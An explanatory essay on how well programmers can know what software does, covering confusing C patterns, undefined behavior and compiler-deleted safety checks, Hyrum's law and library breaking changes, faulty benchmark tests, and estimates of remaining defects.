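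When engineers replace part of a system, they can run the old and new versions side by side on a trial basis. In a delivery system, both versions might receive the same orders while only the old one pays the drivers, and another program compares the results. For a 15 percent tip on $24.50, the old code might produce 367 cents and the new code 368. The team has then found an unwritten rule about half cents, but it still doesn't know whether someone chose to round down or the programming language did so by default. The comparison also covers only what happens during the trial, so a mistake in handling February 29 could go unnoticed for years.

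With enough patience, engineers can recover much of how a program works, because they still have the program and can run it, but the code may contain no trace of why somebody wrote it that way. Automatically translating the Defense system wouldn't supply those reasons, since a tool can carry a rule over into a modern language without anybody learning its purpose. Sometimes the reason is recorded elsewhere. For example, a tax rule may come from a statute, and the payment company's documentation may mention a maximum charge.

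When Avelino and colleagues asked what softens the loss of main developers, documentation was by far the most common answer. The reasons given for one project's survival after such a loss were its thorough documentation and developers who were ready to teach newcomers its rules. Naur thought this kind of personal contact was essential.

Rewriting the system does not remove the problem. The new team at the delivery company must still decide whether to limit tips to $100. If the team leaves the limit out, it may learn why the limit existed when the payment company rejects a $150 tip.

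## Can programmers tell from the code what the program will do?

Welsh answered Langdon that people can inspect source code and understand it. He was assuming that a programmer who finds the right lines will read them correctly. Researchers have tested this on programs of about four lines, and students get many of them wrong. Professionals do much better, but even experts disagree about the behavior of some single lines of C, the language of the Linux kernel.

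### Atoms of confusion

In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (2017), Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues looked for "atoms of confusion", the smallest pieces of code that mislead people. *Atoms of Confusion* (2017), Gopstein's introduction to the project, defines confusion as believing that code will do something other than what it does when a computer runs it.

Two researchers picked out 19 potentially confusing patterns from winning entries in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entrants try to write the least readable program they can. For each pattern, the researchers wrote pairs of tiny programs, one containing the pattern and one doing the same thing in plainer code. Then 73 people worked out by hand what 84 of these programs would print. They gave significantly more wrong answers with 15 of the 19 patterns than with the plainer code. The other four patterns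 made little or no difference, so researchers can't rely on their own sense of what is confusing.

The worst pattern was a number with a zero in front:

```
printf("%d", 013)
```

This prints 11. In C, a leading zero means the number is in base eight, so 013 is one eight plus three. In their conference talk, Gopstein and colleagues reported that the share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower for this version than for one that used 11. If a programmer at the delivery company lists the suggested tips in cents as 1000, 0500 and 0250 so that the columns line up, the app will suggest $10.00, $3.20 and $1.68.

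Another of the patterns takes two lines:

```
#define M1 64 - 1
V1 = M1 * 2;
```

The first line defines M1 as 64 - 1. C replaces M1 with that text before it does any arithmetic, so the second line computes 64 - 1 * 2. Multiplication comes first, which makes the result 62. A reader who takes M1 to be 63 would expect 126. In a real program, the definition may be in a different file from the line that uses it.

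In a second experiment, 43 people worked through four of the contest programs, either with the patterns or without them. People given the versions without the patterns gave up a quarter as often and were five times as likely to get the entire output right. The contest rewards unreadable code, so removing the patterns from an ordinary program would probably help less.

Ordinary programs contain these confusing patterns. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) reports that a later study of 14 popular C and C++ projects found one of the 15 confirmed patterns every 23 lines on average. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 32.4 million lines would contain about 1.4 million. Projects with more of these patterns also tend to have more security vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that misreading caused the vulnerabilities, since complicated programs may have more of both. Some programmers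 use the patterns on purpose. Kernighan and Pike's well-known book on programming recommends one of them, a shorthand that fits a four-line choice between two values on a single line.

### Students and professionals

Langhout and Aniche repeated the first experiment in another language, Java, with 132 computer science students, most of them in their first year. The students gave wrong answers 37 percent of the time when a program contained one of the patterns (145 of 390 answers) and 13 percent of the time when it did not (55 of 410). The difference was statistically significant for seven of the 14 patterns tested. Seven of the original patterns had no equivalent in Java, in some cases because Java forbids such code, so the choice of language can prevent some misunderstandings.

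The students recognized some of the dangerous patterns but not others. One pattern, in a line from the delivery app, would look like this:

```
if (tip > 10000) tip = 10000; flag_for_review();
```

The app flags every tip for review, although the code seems to flag only large ones. Without curly braces to group the two instructions, only the first depends on the condition. Students got 13 of 32 programs of this type wrong. Shown both versions side by side, 28 of 30 students said the one without braces was more confusing, so they could see the danger. Fewer saw a danger in the leading zero, and a reader who sees nothing odd about 013 has no reason to look up what it means. Students got it wrong 16 times out of 20, yet only five of 18 found it more confusing than the alternative, and eight found the alternative more confusing.

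The patterns can also slow people down. *Seeing confusion through a new lens* tracked the eyes of 32 novices reading Python programs. Making the order of operations explicit cut the time they spent on that part of the code by up to 38.6 percent.

Professionals make far fewer of these mistakes. For *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked five master's students and nine professionals to explain their reasoning aloud as they worked through eight small programs each, most of which contained a suspect pattern. The students got 14 of 40 wrong and the professionals 3 of 72. All nine professionals worked at the same company, and an observer was in the room, which may have made them more careful. Still, error rates among first-year students are weak evidence about the people who maintain the Linux kernel.

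Listening to the participants also showed that a correct answer can hide a misunderstanding. One of the professionals, who wrote code for a popular C++ library, correctly evaluated the expression 0 && 1 || 2 (&& means "and", || means "or"). He believed that neither operator takes precedence, so he worked from left to right. In fact && takes precedence, which here gives the same order. His rule would have given the wrong answer for 2 || 1 && 0, which is true, not false. By the five tests, he could predict what the line would do but not explain why.

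Wrong answers can mislead researchers as well. Seven of the 17 errors came partly or entirely from something other than the pattern under study. A programmer with 39 years of experience worked out two numbers correctly, then reported them in the wrong order.

### When the language gives no answer

The rules of the language give each of these small programs one correct output. Gopstein's group excluded code whose output the rules don't determine. Such code is common in C. The C standard, which defines the language, sets no requirements for some operations, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a list. Programmers call the result undefined behavior.

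Part of the reason is that processors differ. If a program stores the number 1 in 32 bits and shifts those bits 32 places to the left, the result is 0 on ARM chips, which most phones use, and 1 on the x86 chips in most PCs. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) explains that a standard could require the same result everywhere, but compilers would then have to add instructions to check for such cases, and programs would run more slowly. Java does check for reads past the end of a list, despite the slowdown, and gives an error when one happens. The designers of C chose instead to trust programmers never to do such things.

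Compilers make use of this trust. A compiler doesn't translate source code line by line into equivalent instructions. It also optimizes the program, which means rearranging and removing parts so that it runs faster. While doing so, it may assume that undefined behavior never happens. Wang and colleagues, who worked at MIT, studied what this does to safety checks. Their first example, slightly shortened, comes from code that is about to store a message in memory:

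```
if (buf + len >= buf_end) return;   /* message too long */
if (buf + len < buf) return;        /* the sum wrapped around */
/* write len bytes, starting at buf */
```

The space for the message begins at address `buf` and ends at address `buf_end`, and `len` is the length of the message. The code is easiest to follow on an imaginary computer with only 1,000 memory addresses, numbered 0 to 999, where a sum that goes past 999 starts again from 0, like a car's odometer.

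Suppose the space for the message runs from 900 to 949, so buf is 900 and buf_end is 950. An attacker sends a 200-byte message. The sum 900 + 200 wraps around to 100. The first line tests whether 100 is at least 950, which it isn't, so the program continues. The second line, which the programmer wrote for this situation, tests whether 100 is less than 900. It is, so the program stops before it can do any damage.

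But the C standard makes it undefined for an address to wrap around, so the compiler may assume that it never does. Under that assumption, adding a length to an address can't make the address smaller, so the second test can never succeed and the compiler deletes the line. The attacker's message then passes the first test, and the program writes 200 bytes into a space for 50, overwriting whatever comes next. Wang and colleagues found checks like this in the Chromium browser, the Linux kernel and the software that runs Python programs.

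A programmer who knows the rule can avoid the problem by comparing the message's length with the space left instead of computing the sum. The space left is 950 − 900 = 50, so a message of length 200 is too long.

Their second example is a real vulnerability in the Linux kernel, listed in the public catalog of security flaws as CVE-2009-1897:

```
struct sock *sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun) return POLLERR;
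```

The variable tun is a pointer, so it holds the address of other data. A null pointer holds zero and points to nothing. The first line fetches a value from the data at tun, and the second returns an error if tun is null. The lines are in the wrong order, because the program should test a pointer before using it.

On its own, this mistake was minor. The kernel normally can't read address zero, so a null pointer would end the current process on the first line. An attacker who made address zero readable could get past that line, but the test on the second line would still stop them.

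The compiler GCC removed this protection by deleting the second line. Using a null pointer is undefined behavior, so GCC could assume that the first line never does so, and therefore that tun is not null, which made the second line unnecessary. An attacker could then get past both lines and gain privileges they weren't supposed to have.

These two lines include a test for a null pointer, but the processor never performs it. Even Batson's method of stepping through a program to see which lines ran can mislead here, because programmers often turn off optimization when debugging, and that version of the program may still contain the test.

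### Unstable code

Wang and colleagues call code like this unstable. They imagine a version of C in which addresses and numbers wrap around when they overflow and zero is an address like any other. Many programmers believe that C already works this way. Code is unstable if the C standard allows a compiler to replace it with something else, but the same replacement would change what the program does in the imagined version. Code that is useless in both versions is dead rather than unstable.

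This let them search for unstable code automatically. Their program, Stack, runs an optimizer on the code twice, first without the assumption that undefined behavior never happens and then with it. Anything the optimizer removes only the second time is probably unstable. Stack can't find unstable code that this optimizer leaves unchanged, and it raises false alarms about dead code that the optimizer fails to remove the first time.

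Stack found 160 previously unreported bugs, which the developers of the affected programs confirmed and fixed. Wang and colleagues also estimated that 40 percent of the 8,575 software packages containing C or C++ code in Debian Wheezy, a version of a free operating system, have some unstable code. That is about 3,400 packages, but a package counts even if it has only one piece of unstable code, and not every such piece gives an attacker a way in.

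Compilers differ in which checks they delete. Wang and colleagues gave six unstable checks to 12 compilers, including several versions of GCC. The 2001 version of GCC deleted one check, the 2006 version two, the 2007 version three, and the 2013 version five. Clang, another compiler, deleted the one check that the 2013 version kept. So a program can run correctly for ten years and then lose a safety check because somebody upgraded the compiler, even though nobody changed the source code.

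### What experts expect

Memarian and Sewell (2016), in *What is C in practice?*, give reason to doubt that these programmers' unfamiliarity with the rules is the whole explanation. Between April and September 2015, they asked C programmers how the language behaves in practice and received 323 responses. Of these respondents, 230 claimed expertise in systems programming, 70 in the C standard and 64 in the inner workings of compilers. Eight had served on the committees that write the C or C++ standard. The respondents volunteered, mostly through technical mailing lists and blogs, so they probably know the language better than the average C programmer.

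One question was what happens when a program reads a variable before anyone has stored a value in it. In the delivery app, this might happen to the tip percentage if a customer skips the tipping screen. The respondents were asked about compilers in current use, and they split as follows:

| What reading the variable does | Share |
|---|---|
| Undefined behavior: the compiler may do anything with the program | 43% |
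| Makes the result of any calculation with it unpredictable | 13% |
| Gives an arbitrary value, which may differ on the next reading | 6% |
| Gives an arbitrary value, which stays the same | 35% |

The differences matter to the customer. If the value stays the same, the app might add a tip of 37 percent, but the receipt and the charge will at least agree. If the value can change between readings, the receipt might show a tip of 37 percent while the charge includes one of 12 percent. If the compiler may do anything, it could also remove the limit on tips.

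The most popular answer correctly describes the standard. But the question was about compilers, and the researchers concluded that the main compilers did not use all the freedom the standard allowed. Several compiler developers seemed to favor the second answer, while a significant number of programmers relied on the fourth. Even someone who had memorized the standard could therefore not tell from it which of the permitted behaviors a compiler would produce.

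Another question was about two objects that a program had created separately in memory. If a programmer subtracts the first object's address from the second's, and later adds the difference to the first address, can the program use the result to reach the second object? Of the respondents, 48 percent said this would work, 26 percent said it would only sometimes work, and 13 percent said it wouldn't. More than a third knew of real programs that relied on it, though some of these respondents thought the programs shouldn't.

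The standard does not allow this, apparently because some older machines divided their memory into separate segments, and the distance between two segments had no clear meaning. It usually works on modern machines, and the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems use it to give each processor its own copy of certain variables. But compilers sometimes assume that nobody does it when they optimize code. A developer of QEMU, a program that imitates other computers, admitted that his code broke the rule and said he trusted the makers of GCC and Clang not to "do something dumb here".

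His reasoning helps explain how the C described in the standard, the C that compilers implement and the C that programmers rely on can all differ. The committee writes a single standard to cover every kind of machine, including machines that hardly anyone still uses. Compiler developers use the freedom it gives them wherever their current methods can make programs faster, and this changes with each compiler version. Programmers mostly learn what works by trying it. Once enough important programs depend on a behavior, compiler developers have a reason to preserve it, even if the standard allows them to break it.

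### The dispute over who is at fault

In 2008, US-CERT, a computer security team of the US government, published a warning about a program that crashed because GCC had deleted a check like the one on buf + len. It advised programmers to avoid newer versions of GCC. GCC's developers objected that the standard allows this optimization and that many other compilers perform it, according to *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2015). US-CERT later changed "gcc" to "some C compilers" in the warning.

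Programmers and compiler developers had been arguing for years. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that such optimizations "make no sense". A developer of the database Postgres called them a "creative reinterpretation of basic C semantics". The compiler developers replied that the optimizations are legal and that programmers should fix their broken code. One respondent to the Cambridge survey accused the developers of LLVM, the project behind Clang, of taking undefined behavior to mean "we can miscompile the program and get better benchmarks". He preferred Microsoft's compiler team, who in his view treated undefined behavior as a possible security hole that the compiler should report.

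The compiler developers are right about the rules. The kernel programmer used the pointer before testing it, and the check on buf + len relies on something the standard doesn't guarantee. They also have a good practical argument. In the delivery app, a function that prints receipts might first test whether the order is null. If the code that calls the function has already used the order, the test is useless, and deleting it saves time without harming anyone. The compiler deletes this test for the same reason it deleted the kernel's. The code doesn't show which tests a programmer added out of habit and which ones protect against an attack.

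But the programmers have a point too, because the compiler could warn them when it deletes a safety check and usually doesn't. Wang and colleagues think that it should, and that the designers of future languages should be more careful about leaving behavior undefined. They accept that the deleted checks are bugs, but say the bugs are so subtle that recognizing them takes detailed knowledge of the standard. It seems unreasonable to blame individual programmers for a misunderstanding that appears in an estimated 3,400 software packages.

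The importance of the dispute depends partly on how much faster these optimizations make programs. In 2015, Wang and colleagues thought it unclear how to remove undefined behavior from C without making programs significantly slower. For some optimizations the gain may be small. A survey respondent who had worked on Chrome and LLVM said he had convinced the Chrome team to leave one such optimization off, because it did not make Chrome any faster and people misunderstood it. He gave no measurements, and other programs may benefit more.

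### Checking what the compiler did

Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's assumptions. Another respondent compiled old low-level code with a setting that stops the compiler from deleting tests for null pointers, which would have preserved the one in the kernel. Lowering the optimization level is less reliable. The Postgres developers tried it, but Wang and colleagues found that some compilers delete unstable checks even at level zero, which should disable all optimization.

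Other settings make a program report undefined behavior while it runs. GCC can stop a program when a sum grows too large for its variable, and Clang can detect several more kinds of undefined behavior. These checks only catch what happens during a particular run, so the delivery company would learn about the missing tip percentage only if a tester skipped the tipping screen. Stack examines the code without running it, so it doesn't depend on which screens a tester visits, though it can miss undefined behavior for the reasons above.

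For most of the fragments in Gopstein's experiments, a programmer can find out what the code does in under a minute. One of the Java students, unsure when a variable would change, wrote that they "would probably have to just run the code to find out". Running it would be conclusive, because Java allows only one result. The student could also look up the rule, which applies to every program that uses the same construction.

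When a program has undefined behavior, running it shows only how one compiler handled it. Programmers can learn what they can't rely on from the standard's list of undefined operations, and they can examine the binary to see what the compiler produced. To find out whether the compiler kept the kernel's test for a null pointer, an engineer can display the machine instructions for that function and look for one that compares the pointer with zero. If the comparison is missing, the engineer can swap the two lines so that the program tests the pointer before using it. Even if it is there, they would have to check again after the next compiler upgrade, or swap the lines anyway.

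## Do documented interfaces describe what other programs depend on?

The QEMU developer who trusted the makers of GCC not to break his code was relying on something they had never promised. Programmers who use a library, a package of ready-made code, often do the same without noticing. In theory they depend only on the library's interface, so its maintainers can change anything else without telling them. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google who spent years improving code that many of the company's programs share, found that even the simplest change to a library could cause failures in some distant system.

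Hyrum's law says that once an API has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", no matter what its developers promise. Those behaviors include the speed of an operation, the wording of an error message, and bugs. Google's book on software engineering compares the law to entropy, because engineers can plan for it and limit the damage but can't get rid of it.

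### An order that nobody promised

The book's example is the hash table, a common way to store a set of items so that a program can find any of them quickly. The program computes a number from each item, called its hash, and uses it to choose a slot for the item. It lists the set by going through the slots in sequence, so the items come out in an order unrelated to the order in which they were added. In the book, a program stores apple, banana, carrot, durian and eggplant, and gets back durian, carrot, apple, eggplant and banana.

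Suppose the delivery app keeps the discounts on an order in a library's hash table. One order has two discounts, "member" for 10 percent off and "voucher" for $5 off. A simple hash adds up the positions of a name's letters in the alphabet, which gives 56 for "member" and 92 for "voucher". Each discount's slot number is the remainder after dividing its hash by the number of slots.

| Discount | Hash | Slot in a table of 7 | Slot in a table of 10 |
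|---|---|---|---|
| member | 56 | 0 | 6 |
| voucher | 92 | 1 | 2 |

With seven slots, the app gets the member discount first, so a $20 order drops to $18 and then to $13. Later, the library's developers enlarge the table to ten slots to make it faster. The app now gets the voucher first, so the order drops to $15 and then, with 10 percent off, to $13.50. The customer pays 50 cents more, although the delivery company only installed the new version of the library. The app's programmers had relied, without noticing, on an order that the library's developers never promised.

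Programmers have good reasons to change the order in which a hash table lists its items. Google's book mentions faster hashing methods and protection against hash flooding, an attack in which someone sends a program thousands of names that all belong in the same slot, making each one slow to find. A hash that attackers can't predict prevents this, but it also makes the order unpredictable.

The designers of some programming languages now randomize the order, either with each version of the library or each time a program runs, to stop people from relying on it. If the delivery app got its two discounts in random order, a test that expects a price of $13 would fail about half the time. The chance of it passing ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so the programmer would probably find the mistake soon after writing the code. A warning in the documentation is less effective. The blogger eaftan,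 in *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, expects users to rely on such behavior however prominent the warning is.

Randomizing the order doesn't fully prevent programs from depending on it. According to Google, some programs use the random order as an inefficient source of random numbers, and they would break if the order became fixed again.

If one program sends the contents of a hash table to another over a network, the receiving program's programmers may also come to rely on the order of the contents without knowing that a hash table is involved.

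### How many users it takes

Suppose that each user relies on a particular unpromised behavior with probability p, and that users are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of n users relies on it is then:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each user independently has a 0.001 chance of relying on a behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 5 percent with 50 users, 39 percent with 500 and 99.3 percent with 5,000. An author with 5,000 users could ask 50 of them, hear that none relies on the behavior, and still be almost certain to break somebody's program by changing it.

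Real users are not independent, because they copy code from one another and learn from the same tutorials. If the 5,000 users were really 500 groups of ten who shared the same code, the chance that at least one user relied on the behavior would be 39 percent, though any break would then affect ten users at once. The chance also depends heavily on p. If one user in a million would rely on a behavior, the chance that at least one of 5,000 users does is 0.5 percent.

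The "all" in Wright's law is therefore an exaggeration if taken literally. If a library had 5,000 users and 1,000 unpromised behaviors, each with p = 0.001, about seven of those behaviors would go unused on average. That wouldn't help the library's developers much, because they wouldn't know which behaviors were unused.

### What the users of popular libraries use

Several studies seem to contradict Hyrum's law, because they found that programs use only a small part of the libraries they depend on. Harrand, Benelallam and colleagues (2019), in *API Beauty is in the eye of the Clients*, tested both ideas on Maven Central, the most popular public collection of libraries for Java and related languages. They took its 94 most popular libraries and about 830,000 clients (programs that list at least one of these libraries as a dependency), which made about 2.2 million client-library pairs. They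 searched the clients' binaries for uses of each library's public types, the named building blocks it offers to other programs.

In 41 percent of the pairs, the client never directly used the library it listed. Some libraries aren't meant for direct use, and some programmers had apparently copied a list of dependencies from another project or forgotten to remove an old entry.

The share of a library's types that went unused depended on how many clients did use the library. The researchers first treated every version of a library separately, which left many versions with only a few clients. In half of these versions, more than 71.8 percent of the types had no users. When the researchers counted only the most popular version of each library, the median share of unused types fell to 2.6 percent. Commons IO, a library for working with files, offers 112 types, and its nearly 22,000 clients together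 used all of them. The database library Hibernate was an exception, with 81.8 percent of its 2,746 types unused, but that version had only 453 clients.

However, most types had few users. In the median library, 80.2 percent of the types were used by at least one client but by fewer than 10 percent of all clients. For SLF4J, a library for recording what a program does, 94 percent of clients used only two of its types. So most clients need only a few features, as the earlier studies found, but with enough clients almost every feature has a user.

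*Towards Supporting Open Source Library Maintainers with Community-Based Analytics* (2025) reports lower use, but covers only 50 client projects per library. On average, these projects used 16 percent of a library's methods, the operations that a program can call. Apache HttpComponents Client, which handles web requests, has 2,923 methods. Its 50 clients used 1,308 of them, but 1,085 of those were used by only one client, so another client would probably have used methods that none of the 50 did.

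Neither study tests Hyrum's law itself, because Wright's claim is about behavior that a library's developers never chose to offer, and even an obscure type is something they did offer. Nobody can count how much of that other behavior goes unused, because no list of it exists. Counting uses in the client's code wouldn't reveal it either. For example, the delivery app's binary contains the same instructions for going through the set of discounts whether or not the price depends on their order. The findings of Harrand and colleagues do make the law more plausible, since they show that a large group of users will try almost anything available to them.

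### Updates that should not break anything

Studies of updates come closer to testing the law. Many library authors number their releases by a convention called semantic versioning. In version 2.4.1, the major number is 2, the minor number is 4 and the patch number is 1. Authors should raise the major number when a change might break clients, the minor number when they add a feature, and the patch number when they fix a bug. Programmers who use npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, get new minor and patch releases automatically unless they change the default setting.

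Venturini, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *I depended on you and you broke me*, measured how often such updates break something in a random sample of 384 npm packages. They rebuilt past releases of each package with the versions of its direct dependencies from that time, then ran the package's own tests. Of 3,230 releases, 1,276 failed. They checked the failures by hand and traced 450 to a change in a library. Those 450 failures affected 45 packages, or 11.7 percent of the sample.

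They came from 64 cases of a library breaking a client. Minor and patch releases each accounted for 28 cases (44 percent), so seven in eight came from releases that should have been safe. But the study set out to examine only minor and patch updates, so it doesn't show that they are riskier than major ones.

One of the cases is a good example of Hyrum's law. In a minor release of Terser, a tool that compresses JavaScript programs, the authors began putting an extra pair of parentheses around some functions:

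```
foo(function(){});      // Terser 4.2.1
foo((function(){}));    // Terser 4.3.0
```

The two lines do the same thing, but the tests of a package called assetgraph-builder failed because they searched Terser's output for the exact text of the old version. The package's developers changed the tests to accept both versions.

In another case, a November 2015 release of the package ember-cli-qunit changed the type of object that one of its functions returned, and nothing broke at the time. Almost three years later, a release of broccoli-plugin fixed a bug in the code that checked such objects. After that, npm could no longer install a package that depended on both. The problem lasted 15 days, during which people downloaded broccoli-plugin about 384,000 times. Testing the 2015 change could not have revealed the problem, because the code it conflicted with did not exist yet.

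In 58 percent of the cases, the change that broke the package was in a library that the package used only through another library. The package's programmers may never have heard of the library that changed.

Venturini and colleagues could not determine how many of the 64 cases were the library authors' fault and how many came from clients using a library in odd ways, because packages rarely come with a formal specification to check their behavior against. Their figures also exclude any break that the clients' tests didn't cover.

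### Fewer breaks in Java

Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Bad?*, repeated a study of Maven Central by Raemaekers and colleagues, which had found breaking changes in 29.0 percent of minor and patch releases and concluded that they were widespread regardless of the versioning rules. Ochoa's team examined 119,879 upgrades from 2005 to 2018 and found a share of 20.1 percent. Their method gave 30.5 percent on the original data, which ended in 2011, so the lower share seems to come from the newer releases and not from the change of method. The annual share fell from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018.

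They also report that 83.4 percent of all upgrades comply with semantic versioning. This figure slightly overstates compliance, because it includes major releases and early versions numbered below 1.0, in which the rules allow any change.

Only 7.9 percent of the 293,817 clients used something that the next release of a library would break. Most breaking changes were to parts of a library that no client used, which fits the finding that most clients need only a few features.

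But Ochoa and colleagues counted only changes that prevent a client from connecting to the library, such as the removal of a method that the client calls. Their tool finds nothing wrong if the new version still has every method, even if one of them now returns the discounts in a different order. It wouldn't count the extra parentheses either. Their results show that Java library developers have become better at keeping the listed interface stable, but not how often clients rely on anything else.

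### Tests that reject correct solutions

Unwritten requirements have also caused trouble in the evaluation of AI models. In the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model gets the codebase of a real open-source project and a description of something that needs fixing, and has to change the code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a solution counts as correct if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and other tests that passed before still do. OpenAI created the Verified version partly because some tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific and could reject correct solutions.

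It did not entirely succeed. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138, or 59.4 percent, had tests that reject correct solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* explains that these tests require particular implementation details or check functions that the task doesn't describe. The article applies the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark, but the audit shows only that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, have faulty tests. Such tests are likely to be more common among problems that models fail. OpenAI makes some of those models, so it has an interest in blaming the tests.

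The delivery company could easily write such a test. Suppose the task is to reject tips over $100 with an error message. The engineer who first solved it wrote "Tip too large", and the test checks for those words. If a second engineer's code rejects the same tips with "Tips are limited to $100", it fails the test even though it meets the task description.

The wording may not matter, in which case the test is wrong. But another part of the app may detect the error by searching its message for "too large", in which case the test is right and the description omits a real requirement. The second engineer can't tell from the description which is true. The first engineer might not know either, since they had no reason to think of the wording as a requirement when they chose it.

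### Finding out what a change will break

The engineers who wrote the hash table can understand their code completely and still not know whether ten slots are safe. They understand it by the five tests, since they can predict the order of any set of names, explain that order and give the reason for the change. But the 50 cents depend on a calculation in the delivery app, which they have never seen.

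Within one company, engineers changing a library can run the tests of every program that uses it and see which fail. This is easier when the programs share a codebase, as most of Google's do. Maintainers of a public library can't run the tests of private programs, and running those of public programs takes a lot of work. Venturini's team needed a month to test its 384 packages. At that rate, testing all 410,433 npm packages that met its criteria would have taken about 89 years, though more people and computers would shorten this. Many packages also have no tests to run. Of the 987,595 packages that depended on at least one other, only about half listed any tests.

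Tests also have to cover the right situation. An order with only a member discount or only a voucher costs the same with either version of the hash table, so the delivery company will discover the problem before its customers do only if somebody has written a test that combines both.

Clients can protect themselves with a lock file, which records the exact version of every library in a working build so that npm keeps installing those versions. The delivery company would then stay on seven slots until somebody updated, but it would miss bug fixes and security patches in the meantime. When it did update, it would get the new order along with every other change since the last update, and its engineers would have to find out which change had raised the price.

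## How many errors remain in software that has been tested and shipped?

Testers don't think to try every combination of inputs, such as discounts, so programs ship with errors. Researchers can count the errors found later and estimate how many remain, but both tasks are harder than they seem.

### Errors per thousand lines

Defect density is the number of errors in a program per thousand lines of code. It depends partly on which lines are counted. In the Linux kernel, 15,000 errors would come to 0.35 per thousand lines if all 43.2 million lines are counted, and 0.46 if only the 32.4 million lines of code are. It also depends on how the code is laid out. If a programmer splits the limit on tips across two lines, the tipping code grows from two lines to three and its defect density falls by a third, even though the error that can lose the driver a dollar is still there.

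The count depends even more on who looks for errors and how. Some of the largest published counts come from Coverity, a company whose tool searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Coverity's *Scan Report on Open Source Software* defines density as the number of defects the tool finds per thousand lines, excluding comments and blank lines. The tool looks for problems such as variables without a value and memory that a program never releases. It wouldn't report the negative tip, because it has no rule that drivers shouldn't pay customers.

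The table below gives Coverity's results per thousand lines of code. The 2011 results are from Silicon UK's *Open Source Code Is As Good As Proprietary, Says Coverity*, and the 2012 results are from SecurityWeek. The rest are from Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published after Synopsys bought Coverity.

| Year | Open-source code | Commercial code |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
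| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 2013 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| 2014 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The open-source figure rose by half between 2011 and 2012, as Coverity went from scanning 37 million lines of open-source code to 68 million. The larger sample probably explains much of the rise, since open-source programs are unlikely to have become that much worse in a year. In 2012, small open-source projects did better than commercial ones, but those with more than a million lines did worse. The 2014 figures cover 500 million lines of open-source code and 9.1 billion of commercial code, but they include only errors that one tool can detect.

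Specialists in safety-critical software report lower error densities. According to Ladkin (2005), Les Hatton achieved about 0.24 errors per thousand executable lines in C by following his own strict procedures. In a newsgroup discussion quoted by Rogers, Rod Chapman gave 0.04 per thousand lines for one finished system, or four errors in 100,000 lines. Chapman counted errors found after delivery, so his figure also depends on how much people used the system.

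Other well-known numbers are hard to trace to a count of errors. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Report Finds Open Source Software Quality Outpaces Proprietary Code* (2014) calls 1.0 the accepted industry standard for good software. In the newsgroup discussion that Rogers quotes, someone recalled seeing the same number. Ladkin reports that he and three colleagues settled on "less than one" in a 2004 discussion. A Colorado State University lecture (2025) lists 0.1 for the Space Shuttle's software among values from the literature, with a note that the figure is controversial.

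At 0.5 errors per thousand lines, a program of 30 million lines, slightly smaller than the Linux kernel, would have 15,000 errors.

This is probably too low for ordinary software, judging by curl, a program for transferring data that is installed more than 20 billion times. Its developers had always run conventional code analyzers on it and had tested it with random input for years before they tried several AI tools. Its lead developer reports that the AI tools led to between 200 and 300 repairs in eight to ten months (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Curl has 176,000 lines, so that is 1.1 to 1.7 errors per thousand lines, more than any figure in the table. Many of the repairs may have been minor, since only about a dozen or more of the errors were vulnerabilities.

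### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Two people who search independently can provide a clue to how much both of them missed. Suppose two engineers review the delivery app without talking to each other. The first finds 40 errors, the second finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second engineer has found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If she finds half of all errors, then her 50 are half of the total:

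```
total  ≈ 40 × 50 / 20 = 100
found  = 40 + 50 − 20 = 70
unseen ≈ 100 − 70     = 30
```

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the 20 errors on both lists are so obvious that any reviewer would notice them. The other errors, 20 found by one engineer and 30 by the other, don't overlap at all. If the app had 600 of these harder errors, two lists of that length would share only one on average (20 × 30 / 600), so they could easily share none. The app could then have 620 errors, 550 of them unseen, and the formula would still give an estimate of 30 unseen.

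Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If one engineer concentrates on payments and the other on vouchers, they will find few of the same errors for that reason alone, and an overlap of four would give a total of 500. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If ten entries on each list are false alarms, and none of those is on both lists, removing them lowers the total to 30 × 40 / 20 = 60 and the number unseen to 10.

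Someone must also decide which finds are the same error, since a missed match makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Anthropic had trouble with this when it used its AI models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many findings Anthropic had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

Engineers can also estimate the remaining errors from the development process. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) treat each stage as creating some faults and catching others. For example, if programmers make 100 errors, reviewers catch 60 and testers catch 30, then ten reach the customer. Bloomfield and Guerra tried the method at a company that develops safety-critical systems, using data from its past projects. The National Academies describe statistical models that combine error records from earlier releases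 with new test results. Past records include only errors that somebody found, so these methods also miss errors that nobody has noticed.

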